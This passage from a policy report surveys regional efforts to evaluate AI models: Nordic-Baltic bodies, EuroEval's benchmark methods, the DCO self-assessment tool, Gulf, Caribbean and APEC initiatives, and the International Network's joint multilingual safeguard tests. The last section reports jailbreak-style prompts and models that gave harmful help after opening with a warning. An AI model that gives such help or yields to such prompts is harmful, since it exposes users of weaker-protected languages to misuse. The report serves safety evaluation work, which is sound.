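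The IDB has an opportunity to start requiring tests in its new projects without waiting for countries to agree on common rules, which may take years. In September 2026 its president, Ilan Goldfajn, led a meeting on an AI strategy for the whole region. The Dominican president, Luis Abinader, told reporters afterwards that regulation was part of the discussion and that countries could develop AI and regulate it at the same time, according to *Abinader participa en diálogo sobre IA del BID* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

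## What have the Nordic and Baltic countries built together?

Like Latin American governments, the Nordic and Baltic governments have no known joint body that tests AI models, although they are mostly richer and have long worked together. Their shared AI centre, New Nordics AI, mainly helps companies and public agencies adopt AI. EuroEval, the region's main shared testing tool, came from a Danish research institute rather than from ministers. It measures how well models handle European languages, which is little help in judging whether they are dangerous. Governments may soon try to do more, because Norway plans to make the safety of the most advanced models its main priority when it chairs the cooperation in 2027.

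### Eight countries and their ministers

Six of the eight countries belong to the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden. Iceland and Norway do not, but they take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) and adopt many of its rules.

The main forum is the Nordic Council of Ministers, which dates from 1971 and consists of separate councils for different subjects. The council for digital policy, MR-DIGITAL, has one minister from each Nordic country and Baltic state, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Nordic Council of Ministers for Digitalisation (MR-Digital)*. Åland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland also send a minister each.

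These ministers took up AI early. In their 2018 declaration, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, they argued that countries able to use AI well while managing its risks would have an advantage over competitors. The OECD's *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025) lists their aims, which included better access to data, ethical guidelines, and standards for hardware and software that support privacy, security and trust. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation. The interest in standards could have led to joint testing, since standards are of little use unless products can be checked against them, but there is no sign that it did.

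Most of the cooperation has aimed to make digital services work across borders. In November 2025 the ministers adopted the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation* (2025), which covers digital identity wallets that people can use to prove who they are. The Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) met in Tallinn the following June and promised to develop "shared and secure AI capabilities", meaning AI that governments can use, for example in crisis management. They also promised to cooperate on infrastructure, data and computing, but did not mention testing what models can do.

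Several of the countries already share a supercomputer, LUMI, which participants in the EU's talks with Latin America cited as a model. Finland hosts it, and Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway and Sweden also belong to its consortium. A joint testing team would therefore not need to begin by studying whether countries could share one.

The newest and most promising commitment is Norway's plan to make frontier AI safety the main focus of its year in the chair. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced the plan when the digital ministers met in Copenhagen in November 2026, as reported in Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministers also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty there, because they worry about depending on a few providers for critical services. It is unclear whether Norway wants joint safety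 tests, common positions in international talks or something else. The chair can put a proposal on the agenda, but other governments would have to help pay for it.

### What New Nordics AI does

New Nordics AI grew out of a 2024 recommendation by an expert group on ethical AI. It opened in October 2025 with its main secretariat in Stockholm. Its five founders are AI Sweden, AI Finland, Denmark's Digital Dogme, TEK Norge and Iceland's language technology centre Almannarómur. The Nordic Council of Ministers is paying 30 million Danish kroner (about 4 million euros) over three years, according to Nordic Innovation, which funds joint business projects. Google and Microsoft are among the other funders, according to New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* (2025).

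New Nordics AI is described as a Nordic-Baltic centre, but all its founders are Nordic. At the launch, it said only that it expected the Baltic states to take part. Iida Lähdemäki, one of the centre's interim leaders, later said in GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action* that the three Baltic AI associations would join in the autumn. It is unclear whether they have. The Baltic states may therefore have full seats in the ministers' forum but not yet in the centre meant to carry out the ministers' ambitions.

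The centre's stated tasks are to speed up the use of AI, start innovation projects, contribute to policy and give the region a stronger voice in the EU. They do not include evaluation or oversight. One of the centre's first projects, the AI Act Implementation Network, gives companies tools and guidance for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network*, it is meant especially for start-ups and small firms without lawyers.

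So far the centre has mapped the region's AI start-ups and the funding available to them, and has begun choosing joint projects for the public sector. It also planned to set up an AI support hub for companies and authorities during 2026.

Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson, the other interim leader, told GRIP that the region lacks people who can audit AI models. Icelandic companies tend to have small IT teams and leave most auditing to outside firms. He mainly meant audits of how a company uses AI and whether that use complies with the AI Act, and he expects lawyers and auditors to learn the technology. They could check a company's records, but would need more training to test its models. If all eight countries are short of the same specialists, sharing a few would make sense.

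Guðmundsson also said an AI tool that works for Sweden's tax authority would very likely work in Iceland. That may be true of software that looks for odd patterns in tax returns, but a chatbot that answers questions well in Swedish could still make serious mistakes in Icelandic. Someone would have to check it in Icelandic before Iceland adopted it, which is why the region needs tests in several languages.

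The ministers could afford a testing team. Their grant comes to about 1.3 million euros a year, and five evaluators would cost 600,000 euros a year if each cost 120,000, twice the figure used earlier for Latin America. But New Nordics AI might be the wrong place for the team, because it is supposed to promote AI and takes money from Google and Microsoft, whose models the team would have to test.

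The centre might be better suited to coordinating test material. In October 2025 the Nordic culture ministers agreed to fund a network on language models, which New Nordics AI leads, according to Digital Watch's *Nordic ministers fund AI language model network*. The network brings together national specialists to protect smaller languages. Teigland (2026), in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, argues on behalf of Norway's language council that the Nordic countries should build their own models because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always match theirs. The same reasoning applies to testing, because an American developer loses little money if its safeguards work badly in Faroese and so has little commercial reason to check.

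### How EuroEval tests a model

EuroEval began as ScandEval, a free program for testing language models in the Scandinavian languages. Nielsen described it in *ScandEval* (2023) while working at the Alexandra Institute in Denmark. The original version had four tasks, and anyone could use it to test models from Hugging Face. Nielsen ran more than 100 models and published a leaderboard.

| Task | What the model does | Source of the test items |
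|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Marks the names of people, places and organisations | Existing collections of labelled text |
| Sentiment | Labels a text positive, neutral or negative | Danish tweets, Norwegian and Swedish reviews |
| Grammar | Decides whether a sentence is correct | Real sentences, half of the method being to damage some automatically |
| Question answering | Finds the answer in a passage | Google searches that people translated from English |

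The grammar test uses a program to produce a lot of material with little effort. The program takes a sentence and either removes one word or swaps two neighbouring words. This doesn't always create a mistake. Without the adjective, the Danish sentence "Den røde bil er stor" (the red car is big) becomes "Den bil er stor", which is still correct. Nielsen therefore stopped the program from removing adjectives and several other kinds of word. The method produced tests in Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese and both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk.

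The drawback is that no person labels each sentence. *NorBench* (2023), a rival benchmark for Norwegian, criticised ScandEval because half of its Norwegian tests, those for grammar and question answering, lacked human annotation. People also rarely make mistakes by swapping two random words, so a model could pass the grammar test and still miss the errors that Norwegian schoolchildren make. The translated Google searches show what English-speaking users wanted to know, which may have little to do with life in Norway.

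ScandEval's developers later extended it to other European languages and renamed it EuroEval. An old software listing for EuroEval, *The robust European language model benchmark*, has labels for 13 languages, including Finnish and the five that ScandEval supported, but none for Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian. EuroEval may have added these three languages since.

Nielsen found that Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are so similar that models trained on one tended to do well in the others. This carried over much less to Icelandic and Faroese. Nielsen studied fairly small models, and today's chatbots may differ, but it would be risky to assume that a safeguard that works in Danish also works in Icelandic. Finnish and Estonian come from a different language family. A regional test suite might need a little less material for the three closest languages, but would need separate material for most of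 the others.

### Comparing two models

A single run can give a misleading score, so ScandEval runs each test ten times and averages the results. In each run, it first trains the model on 1,024 examples of the task, with a different random starting point. It then tests the model on 2,048 items drawn at random with replacement from the 2,048-item test set, so some items come up more than once and about 37% don't come up at all. Testers can't usually retrain a closed chatbot like this, so they normally put a few solved examples in its prompt instead.

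Each average also gets a 95% confidence interval. The formula printed in Nielsen's paper must contain a mistake, because it adds up the scores themselves instead of measuring how much they vary. A model with an average of 62 would get a margin of 135 points either way. The usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × s / √10

Here s is the standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures how far they spread around their average. The following scores are percentages of correct answers, invented to show how a comparison works.

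| | Scores in ten runs | Average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61, 63, 60, 62, 64, 61, 59, 63, 62, 65 | 62.0 | ±1.1 |
| Model B | 60, 61, 58, 62, 61, 59, 60, 63, 59, 61 | 60.4 | ±0.9 |

Model A is narrowly ahead of model B. A's interval runs from 60.9 to 63.1 and B's from 59.5 to 61.3. These overlap, but the true averages would meet in the overlap only if chance had raised A's score and lowered B's. The gap between the scores is 1.6 points, slightly more than its margin of √(1.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.5 points.

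This holds only for the questions in the test. A thousand runs would shrink the margin almost to nothing, but they would all use the same 2,048 questions, and a different set might have suited model B better. For a model that gets 62% right, the chance selection of questions adds a margin of about 2.1 points. A ministry choosing between these two models should probably treat them as equally good and buy the cheaper one, unless a question-by-question comparison shows a clear winner.

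To rank models, ScandEval averages each model's task scores within a language and then averages the languages, so that each language counts equally. Nielsen chose this method to reward models that work across Scandinavia, but the ranking can be misleading for a single country. A model that scores 75 in Danish, 70 in Norwegian and 71 in Swedish averages 72 and would rank above one that scores 66, 66 and 81, even though the second model would serve a Swedish agency better.

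EuroEval's Hugging Face page describes it as a non-profit and lists seven team members. According to *EuroEval*, the National Library of Norway's copy of the software, Google, OpenAI, the Icelandic company Miðeind and others donated credits for running models. Google and OpenAI are therefore helping to pay for tests of their own products. They could stop if they disliked the results, although the team could then buy access like any other customer. The software has a permissive licence, so a Nordic or Baltic institution could maintain it if the present team stopped. This makes EuroEval easier to continue than most research projects, but it still has no known recurring budget from the region's governments.

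### What EuroEval leaves out

The four original tasks test skills such as recognising place names in Swedish. None measures a dangerous capability, such as finding a flaw in a power company's software, and EuroEval is not known to have added a task that does. A team testing for cyber or biological risks could reuse little more than EuroEval's methods for repeating tests and reporting uncertainty.

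The original tasks do not measure resistance to misuse either. If a model refused 90% of requests for scam messages in English but only 60% in Latvian, Latvians would be easier to target. EuroEval's language scores would not show this, because a model may understand Latvian well and still apply its safeguards poorly.

Estonia has gone further on its own. The Institute of the Estonian Language, a public research institute, runs an independent leaderboard called *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, with six benchmarks that cover language, knowledge, alignment and safety. The scores are public, and the site has a page for a recent closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. No Latin American public body is known to do anything similar. The safety part probably concerns how chatbots treat ordinary users rather than whether they can help an expert build a weapon. But the leaderboard shows that a public institute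 in a country of 1.4 million people can test leading models in its own language.

The leaderboard is a national project, though, and its tests are in Estonian. A research project called CAALLM is more of a joint effort. Its researchers plan to build open datasets on linguistic and cultural bias in Danish, Swedish, Bokmål, Nynorsk, Faroese and Latvian, according to CAALLM's *Culture-Sensitive Assessment and Adjustment of Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers also want to study what happens inside the models and reduce any biases they find. NordForsk, the Nordic research funder, supports the project, which runs from March 2026 to February 2029, according to AiLab.lv's *Culture-Sensitive Assessment and Adjustment of Large Language Models*.

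The datasets will be parallel, with the same material in every language. This would avoid a problem with MiJaBench, the Brazilian safety test, whose English and Portuguese halves use different source texts. If a model answered the same question fairly in Danish and unfairly in Latvian, the language would be the most likely cause, though a question can also change its meaning in translation or make little sense in another country. CAALLM is a three-year project, so somebody else would have to maintain the datasets after 2029. It focuses on bias, and its published aims don't include dangerous capabilities.

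### Norway and Iceland are still waiting for the AI Act

EU laws do not apply automatically in Norway and Iceland. The EU and the EEA countries outside it must first add a law to the EEA Agreement, often with adjustments. They had not added the AI Act by 12 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), which reproduces a note by the Norwegian ministry. The Act therefore does not yet bind either country through the EEA.

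Norway wants its AI law to follow the EU's AI Act, and originally planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026. The government now hopes to send a bill to parliament in spring 2027, but this depends partly on negotiations with the EU (Estep, 2026, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*). In October the government opened a consultation on the EU's latest amendments to the Act. Existing Norwegian laws on data protection, copyright and crime still cover AI, and Norwegian companies have to follow the AI Act for systems intended for use in the EU.

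The six EU members are further ahead, but they are not yet applying the whole Act either. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The EU has postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

For model testing, the most important difference is that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate a general-purpose model. It can do so when a developer's written information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level. Under rules from July 2026, it can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. It can also tell the developer not to log the testers' activity, so that the company cannot see the questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily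 stop a model from going on the market.

This power is hard to extend to Norway and Iceland because an EU body would be exercising authority over companies in countries outside the EU. The Commission has the exclusive right to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Norwegian ministry wrote in 2024 that the EEA version would need adjustments because of that right, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. The problem may not come up often, because the ministry says Norway has few or no developers of general-purpose models.

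In practice, Norwegians and Icelanders already get some protection from the Act. If the Commission made an American company fix a dangerous fault, the company would probably fix it in Norway and Iceland too, rather than keep a worse version for about six million people. But neither government can count on this, and neither would have an obvious right to see the Commission's confidential results.

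### Joint work by public authorities

National authorities in the region have started to cooperate on applying EU digital law. In GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation*, Cecilia Leveaux, an adviser at the Nordic Council of Ministers, says the Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation brings together people who work on this. She says the Council is also supporting a study of how each country sets up its AI regulatory sandboxes.

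A project called Nordic AI Union has also been examining what a joint sandbox would require. The AI Act allows countries to set one up together. A company with a medical chatbot could then test it once under the supervision of several regulators, who would agree beforehand on what the company had to measure. This would help small countries, provided the company tested the chatbot in each country's language. Norway is building its own sandbox in the meantime, as part of a national AI centre called KI Norge. These sandboxes would mostly cover companies that volunteer, and a developer with a dangerous model is unlikely to volunteer.

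The audit offices of Finland, Norway, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have produced a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, for public auditors who examine government AI systems. It covers topics such as data, model development, performance and fairness. Audit offices normally have the right to demand records from public agencies, so they have better access to those agencies' systems than most AI institutes have to closed models.

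For example, an employment agency might use a model to predict who will still be out of work in a year. Auditors could compare last year's predictions with what happened. If the model was wrong about 15% of native-born job seekers and 30% of immigrants, the agency would have to explain the difference. Auditors could test an AI system this way in any of the eight countries. But the guide, which only two of those countries helped produce, was written for checks on government, so it gives nobody the authority to inspect a private developer's models.

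### Does the region need its own evaluator?

Six of the eight countries are in the EU, which gives them much of what a small region would struggle to get on its own. The table compares what the EU provides with what the Nordic and Baltic countries share among themselves.

| Component | Shared by Nordic and Baltic countries | Available through the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | EuroEval's small team and university researchers | Commission staff and independent experts |
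| Test material | EuroEval's tests; bias datasets planned by CAALLM | Coverage of small languages unclear |
| Computing power | LUMI, which six of the eight share with other countries | European supercomputers |
| Access to models | Public models and donated credits | The Commission can require access |
| Mandate | None known for joint testing | The Commission can evaluate models and act on the results |
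| Recurring budget | None known for testing | A permanent AI Office supervises general-purpose models |

The case for leaving the work to the EU is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help with a biological weapon is equally dangerous in Vilnius and Madrid, so eight countries would gain little by repeating a test that the Commission had done well. They would also compete with the Commission for a small number of specialists. The Commission has already begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A Nordic-Baltic institute with no legal powers would have much more trouble getting answers.

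However, the Commission's powers don't guarantee that anyone tests a model in Latvian or Icelandic. It can investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most powerful models. If a chatbot is somewhat easier to misuse in a language with two million speakers or fewer, that might never count as a systemic risk. The region's governments have the best reason to look for such faults, and they have native speakers who can judge the answers. A small team could test for them and send serious findings to the Commission, which could use its powers over the developer.

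Norway seems unwilling to wait for the EU. In September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started an international appeal for better control of AI (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Norway is also preparing an AI safety strategy.

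In November, Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent to explore joint AI testing (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*). This could do more for Norway's testing ability than anything the eight countries have agreed, because Norwegian staff could learn to run difficult tests at Britain's evaluation institute, one of the most experienced in the world. But Norway would rely on a partner whose own access to American models depends on their developers and the US government. Estonia or Iceland would benefit only if Norway could pass on what it learned.

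An institute for all kinds of testing would therefore be hard to justify, at least while six of the countries can rely on the Commission. A smaller programme on safety in the region's languages looks worthwhile, and much of it could build on EuroEval, the Estonian leaderboard and CAALLM's planned datasets. Iceland and Norway have another reason to want such a programme, since they have neither a seat in the International Network nor the protection of the AI Act.

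Norway could propose joint testing to the other seven governments early in its year as chair. The government has appointed eight experts to assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests, and they are due to report by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). That is two months into Norway's term, which would leave time to make the proposal.

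## Have other regional groups built any testing tools?

Outside Latin America and the Nordic-Baltic area, the closest equivalent to a shared testing tool is the AI Ethics Evaluator, an online questionnaire from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO). Companies and public agencies answer questions about their own AI systems, and no step involves running a model. Governments in the Gulf, the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific have also agreed on AI texts and work plans, but there is no sign that any of these regional groups has jointly tested a model.

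### How the DCO's questionnaire works

The DCO is an intergovernmental organisation for the digital economy. Its 16 members are Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cyprus, Djibouti, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. In February 2025 they adopted seven principles for ethical AI, and that July the DCO launched the Evaluator in Geneva to put the principles into practice (DCO, 2025).

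A user registers, names a country and chooses one of two questionnaires, one for developers of AI systems and one for "deployers" who use them in their work. The user also describes the system's technology, data, field and reach. According to the user guide, DCO's *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025), the DCO collects the country and the description only for statistics. A hospital with a diagnostic system and a warehouse with a scheduling program would therefore get the same questions, though they can mark some as not applicable.

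The questions cover six categories of risk: accountability, transparency, discrimination, privacy, environmental impact and human welfare. In each category, the Evaluator averages the user's answers on severity and on likelihood, both on a scale from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two averages:

risk score = average severity × average likelihood

A score of 1 or 2 is low, a score above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and a score above 9 is high. In one of the guide's examples, a privacy risk with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3 scores 12, which is high. In another, a human oversight risk with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3 scores 6, which is medium. The user then receives a chart of the six scores and a list of recommendations, which are more demanding for higher scores.

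The averaging can hide a serious problem. A clinic's chatbot might, for example, show patients' records to anyone who asks. If the clinic rates this problem 5 for both severity and likelihood, and four other privacy problems 1 for both, each average is 1.8 and the privacy score is 3.24, near the bottom of the medium range. The leak alone would have scored 25. The DCO rightly points out that a good result in one category cannot make up for a bad one in another, but its formula lets low ratings offset high ones within a category.

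The formula is even less suitable for dangerous capabilities. A critical but rare harm scores 5 × 1 = 5, lower than the guide's example of a minor oversight problem. A model that could occasionally help someone make a pathogen might therefore count as a medium risk. None of the six categories covers such capabilities, and the DCO acknowledges that AI systems may still need their own safety and performance assessments.

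The result of a self-assessment also depends on what the user knows. The guide describes likelihood in words, from "rare" to "almost certain", and doesn't tie the ratings to error rates. Two hospitals with the same diagnostic system could honestly rate the likelihood of a mistake at 2 and 4. If both rated the severity at 4, the first would get a medium score of 8 and the second a high score of 16. Running the system on a few hundred local cases would give them a much better basis for their likelihood ratings.

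The Evaluator could still lead to more testing, because it can advise developers to build ways of measuring performance across demographic groups and deployers to run regular fairness assessments. The guide also has a sensible schedule for repeating the questionnaire. Users with high-risk systems should do a full assessment every six months, a quick review every two months, and another assessment immediately after any significant change. Low-risk systems need a full assessment only every 18 months. A regional testing programme could adopt a similar schedule.

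### Is anyone using it?

There is no obvious public figure for how many people or organisations have used the Evaluator. In DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026), ministers meeting that February welcomed its "deployment" but gave no numbers. They said another tool, the AI-REAL portal, was running in eight member states, but it helps governments assess and improve their readiness for AI and doesn't test models either.

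The DCO's summary of its 2025 annual report, published in January (DCO, 2026), has figures for trade, investment and the number of countries in its digital economy index, but none for the Evaluator. The tool was only five months old when the DCO's council approved the report, so low use would not have meant much. Users have to register and choose a country, so the DCO could presumably publish a count easily. Average scores by type of system would be more interesting, because regulators might use them to decide which products to test first.

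The DCO has since added a guidebook to help policymakers turn its principles into laws and strategies. RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026) reports that at the launch in Geneva in July 2026, DCO secretary-general Deemah AlYahya argued that the world has enough AI principles but lacks the capacity to act on them. The same is true of AI testing, and a guidebook alone won't provide that capacity.

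Two of the DCO's other projects might be more useful to testers than the Evaluator. One is its IMPACT platform, which helps members share digital government tools that already work. Djibouti, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia have cooperated through it. If one member wrote a good set of test questions for government chatbots, the platform would be an obvious way to share them with other members.

The other project, which Bahrain leads, is for "data embassies", where a country stores data abroad but keeps control over it. Rwanda, for instance, could place health records and an open-weight model on servers in Bahrain and run its tests there. This would help countries that have useful test data but few GPUs. Bahrain has offered to sign letters of intent with other members, so the scheme probably isn't operating among them yet.

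### The Gulf Cooperation Council

There is no sign that the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) AI team has built a benchmark or tested a model. The GCC consists of the United Arab Emirates and five DCO members (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia). Its digital government ministers approved the AI team in June 2021. By October 2025 the team's work had led to a manual on the ethics of using AI, a framework for AI in public services, and another for using AI in climate prediction and disaster management, according to GCC General Secretariat (2025). The documents' titles suggest that they give guidance on using AI.

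The ethics manual has had some effect on national policy. Bahrain adopted it in July 2025 and launched its own policy on AI use at the same time, as iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025) records. (iGA is Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority.)

The GCC is also working on a unified AI strategy. A committee of digital government officials approved the project and put Bahrain in charge, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*. Kuwait Times' *Kuwait committed to enhancing GCC digital integration* mentions workshops and discussion groups as part of the work. Officials later reviewed a workshop connected with UNESCO's readiness methodology, according to iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain chairs the 28th meeting of the GCC Digital Government*.

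The strategy was still in preparation in October 2025, and it is unclear whether ministers have adopted it since. They met in Bahrain on 29 October 2026, but Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026) reports only general discussion of joint projects, better services and modern technologies.

In a speech in Abu Dhabi, the GCC's secretary general, Jasem Albudaiwi, said that people might exploit AI for harmful activities or cyberattacks, and that the GCC's members have no unified legislative standards. A joint testing team could measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack, but without common legal standards each government would have to decide separately what to do about the result.

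Money should not be an obstacle. Albudaiwi said the members had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI over the past few years. One ten-thousandth of US$10 billion is US$1 million, which would pay five evaluators for more than a year, even at the higher salaries assumed for the Nordic countries. The six countries also share Arabic, so they could use many of the same test questions, with some additions for local dialects and laws.

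The six governments may have a way to get access to closed models. The committee that approved the AI strategy also discussed a Bahraini report on licences from technology providers, and recommended further negotiations to get cheaper and more scalable products. If the governments negotiate prices together, they could also ask for the right to test a model before each major update. A developer might agree to this for six rich customers, even if it would ignore the same request from a small testing institute.

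### The Caribbean

Caribbean governments can take part in the wider eLAC process, but they also have their own group within it. eLAC's board set up the Working Group for the Caribbean on 28 January 2025. It has three subgroups, on AI, on digital sovereignty and cybersecurity, and on electronic government, with ECLAC as its secretariat. The ECLAC official Demetris Herakleous, in *The eLAC Action Plan for the Caribbean*, lists six products that the AI subgroup recommended:

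- standards and guidelines for the quality of data used in AI
- a dialogue on creating a Caribbean language model
- technical assistance for national AI strategies
- a report on AI governance in each country, as part of a regional readiness assessment
- a study of AI's effect on productivity in different sectors
- a practical guide and training for using AI in the public sector

None of these is a model test, and it is unclear how many of them the subgroup has completed. The data standards could make it easier to build a shared test set, and the public-sector training could include a session on checking a chatbot before buying it.

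The language model is the most ambitious idea, and a small evaluation would be a good first step. Caribbean researchers could write several hundred questions about local laws, history and health services, some of them in Haitian Creole or Jamaican Patois, and run them on existing models. If the best models did well, governments could save the cost of building their own. If not, researchers could later use the same questions to test whether a Caribbean model was any better. Regional training seems to have added only a little local knowledge to Latam-GPT, so Caribbean governments should probably find out how much existing models could be improved before they pay for something similar.

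The subgroup on digital sovereignty wants to study data embassies, which could help Caribbean countries that lack suitable computers test models on sensitive records. It also intends to build on two cybersecurity plans, including the Caribbean Community's strategy for 2030. Tests of how well AI agents find flaws in the region's software would fit with that work, but they would be much harder to run safely than a question-and-answer test.

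UNESCO's AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean gives governments advice and is not a testing tool. It is unclear whether the Caribbean Community has its own AI body.

### APEC and the Pacific

The members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) have far more testing expertise than those of any other group here. Its 21 economies include six of the International Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Chile, Mexico and Peru also belong to APEC, so three Latin American governments already meet these six regularly.

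APEC's digital ministers did not use this expertise when they met in Chengdu, China, in July 2026. Their Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026) contains no commitment to test or evaluate AI models. The ministers recognised the risk of deliberate misuse of AI, expressed "deep concern" about online scams, and called for governments to exchange information and good practice. They also encouraged support for open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". Such assurance could include testing, but the ministers did not say what it requires or who should check it.

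A meeting on AI the next day added little. In the meeting's statement (APEC, 2026), member economies encouraged secure AI development and promised to hold policy dialogues on AI within APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group.

China seems to have wanted more than the ministers agreed to. *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, describes a call for mutual recognition of standards and joint work on monitoring risks, early warning and emergency response. The call apparently came from the Chinese hosts. Joint monitoring might have given governments a reason to compare test results, but the ministers left it out of the agreed text and instead acknowledged that members have different approaches to AI policy.

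APEC would be a difficult place to share dangerous-capability tests because both the United States and China are members, and neither government is likely to show the other its best test questions about cyberattacks. Scams may be a better subject, because ministers already agree that they are a problem and most of the test material would not be very sensitive. Researchers in a few willing members could measure how readily the same open-weight models write fake bank messages in Spanish, Vietnamese and Thai, and present the results when the digital ministers next meet, in Viet Nam in 2027.

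Australia, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea also belong to the Pacific Islands Forum. It is unclear whether the Forum has gone beyond policy statements on AI. Its smaller members would probably find it easier to work with Australia's evaluators than to build their own teams. These members could provide questions and native speakers for tests in languages such as Fijian, Samoan and Tok Pisin.

### What each group has

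In the table, "standing staff" includes secretariats, even if they do not employ testers.

| Group | Main recent AI text | Tool | Standing staff | Joint tests of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eLAC Working Group for the Caribbean | Six recommended AI products | None found | ECLAC secretariat; no evaluators found | None found |
| DCO | Kuwait Declaration, February 2026 | AI Ethics Evaluator, a self-assessment | Secretariat; no evaluators found | None found |
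| GCC | AI ethics manual; unified strategy in preparation in October 2025 | None found | Secretariat and an AI team; no evaluators found | None found |
| APEC | Chengdu Statement, July 2026 | None found | Secretariat; no evaluators found | None found |

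## What would a first joint test require, and what stands in the way?

None of these regional groups is known to have tested a model jointly, but the International Network has done so three times. Its second exercise, in early 2025, checked whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. Spanish and Portuguese were not among them, so Latin American governments could fill that gap by copying the method. They would need several hundred well-written prompts and native speakers to grade the answers, but public access to the models would be enough. Keeping several governments committed would probably be harder than running the test.

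### How the Network's members tested models together

The Network started with a pilot in late 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the model's reasoning. After fixing this, Singapore got 96.2%. If each institute had tested a different model, they might have mistaken the software problem for a difference in ability.

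On a reading test, the model scored 73.3% when the British team ran it and 82.7% when the American team did. Neither team had made a mistake, but the scores could not be compared because the Americans had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step.

For the second exercise, the members used prompts about five kinds of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists 251 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. Native speakers produced over 6,000 new prompts by translating the English ones into nine other languages or checking machine translations. For some languages, they covered only part of the set.

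Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in their own computing environments. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the participating institutes also graded the responses, and their grades took precedence when they disagreed with the model's.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 points. Safeguards against trick prompts were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 below for the other.

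The members learned more about grading from the exercise than about the two models. The automated judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 8.3% of French ones. Most often, a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair should be in.

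The human grades had problems too. Most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for borderline cases and more cross-checking.

Translation also caused trouble because machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of it. The Canadian team found that some requests meant to be illegal were legal in Canada. For example, the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there, so a model would have done nothing wrong by helping someone copy the poem.

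In a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise, which Britain led, the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used the same software, the British tool Inspect. This made the results faster to review than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Why AI agents are harder to test

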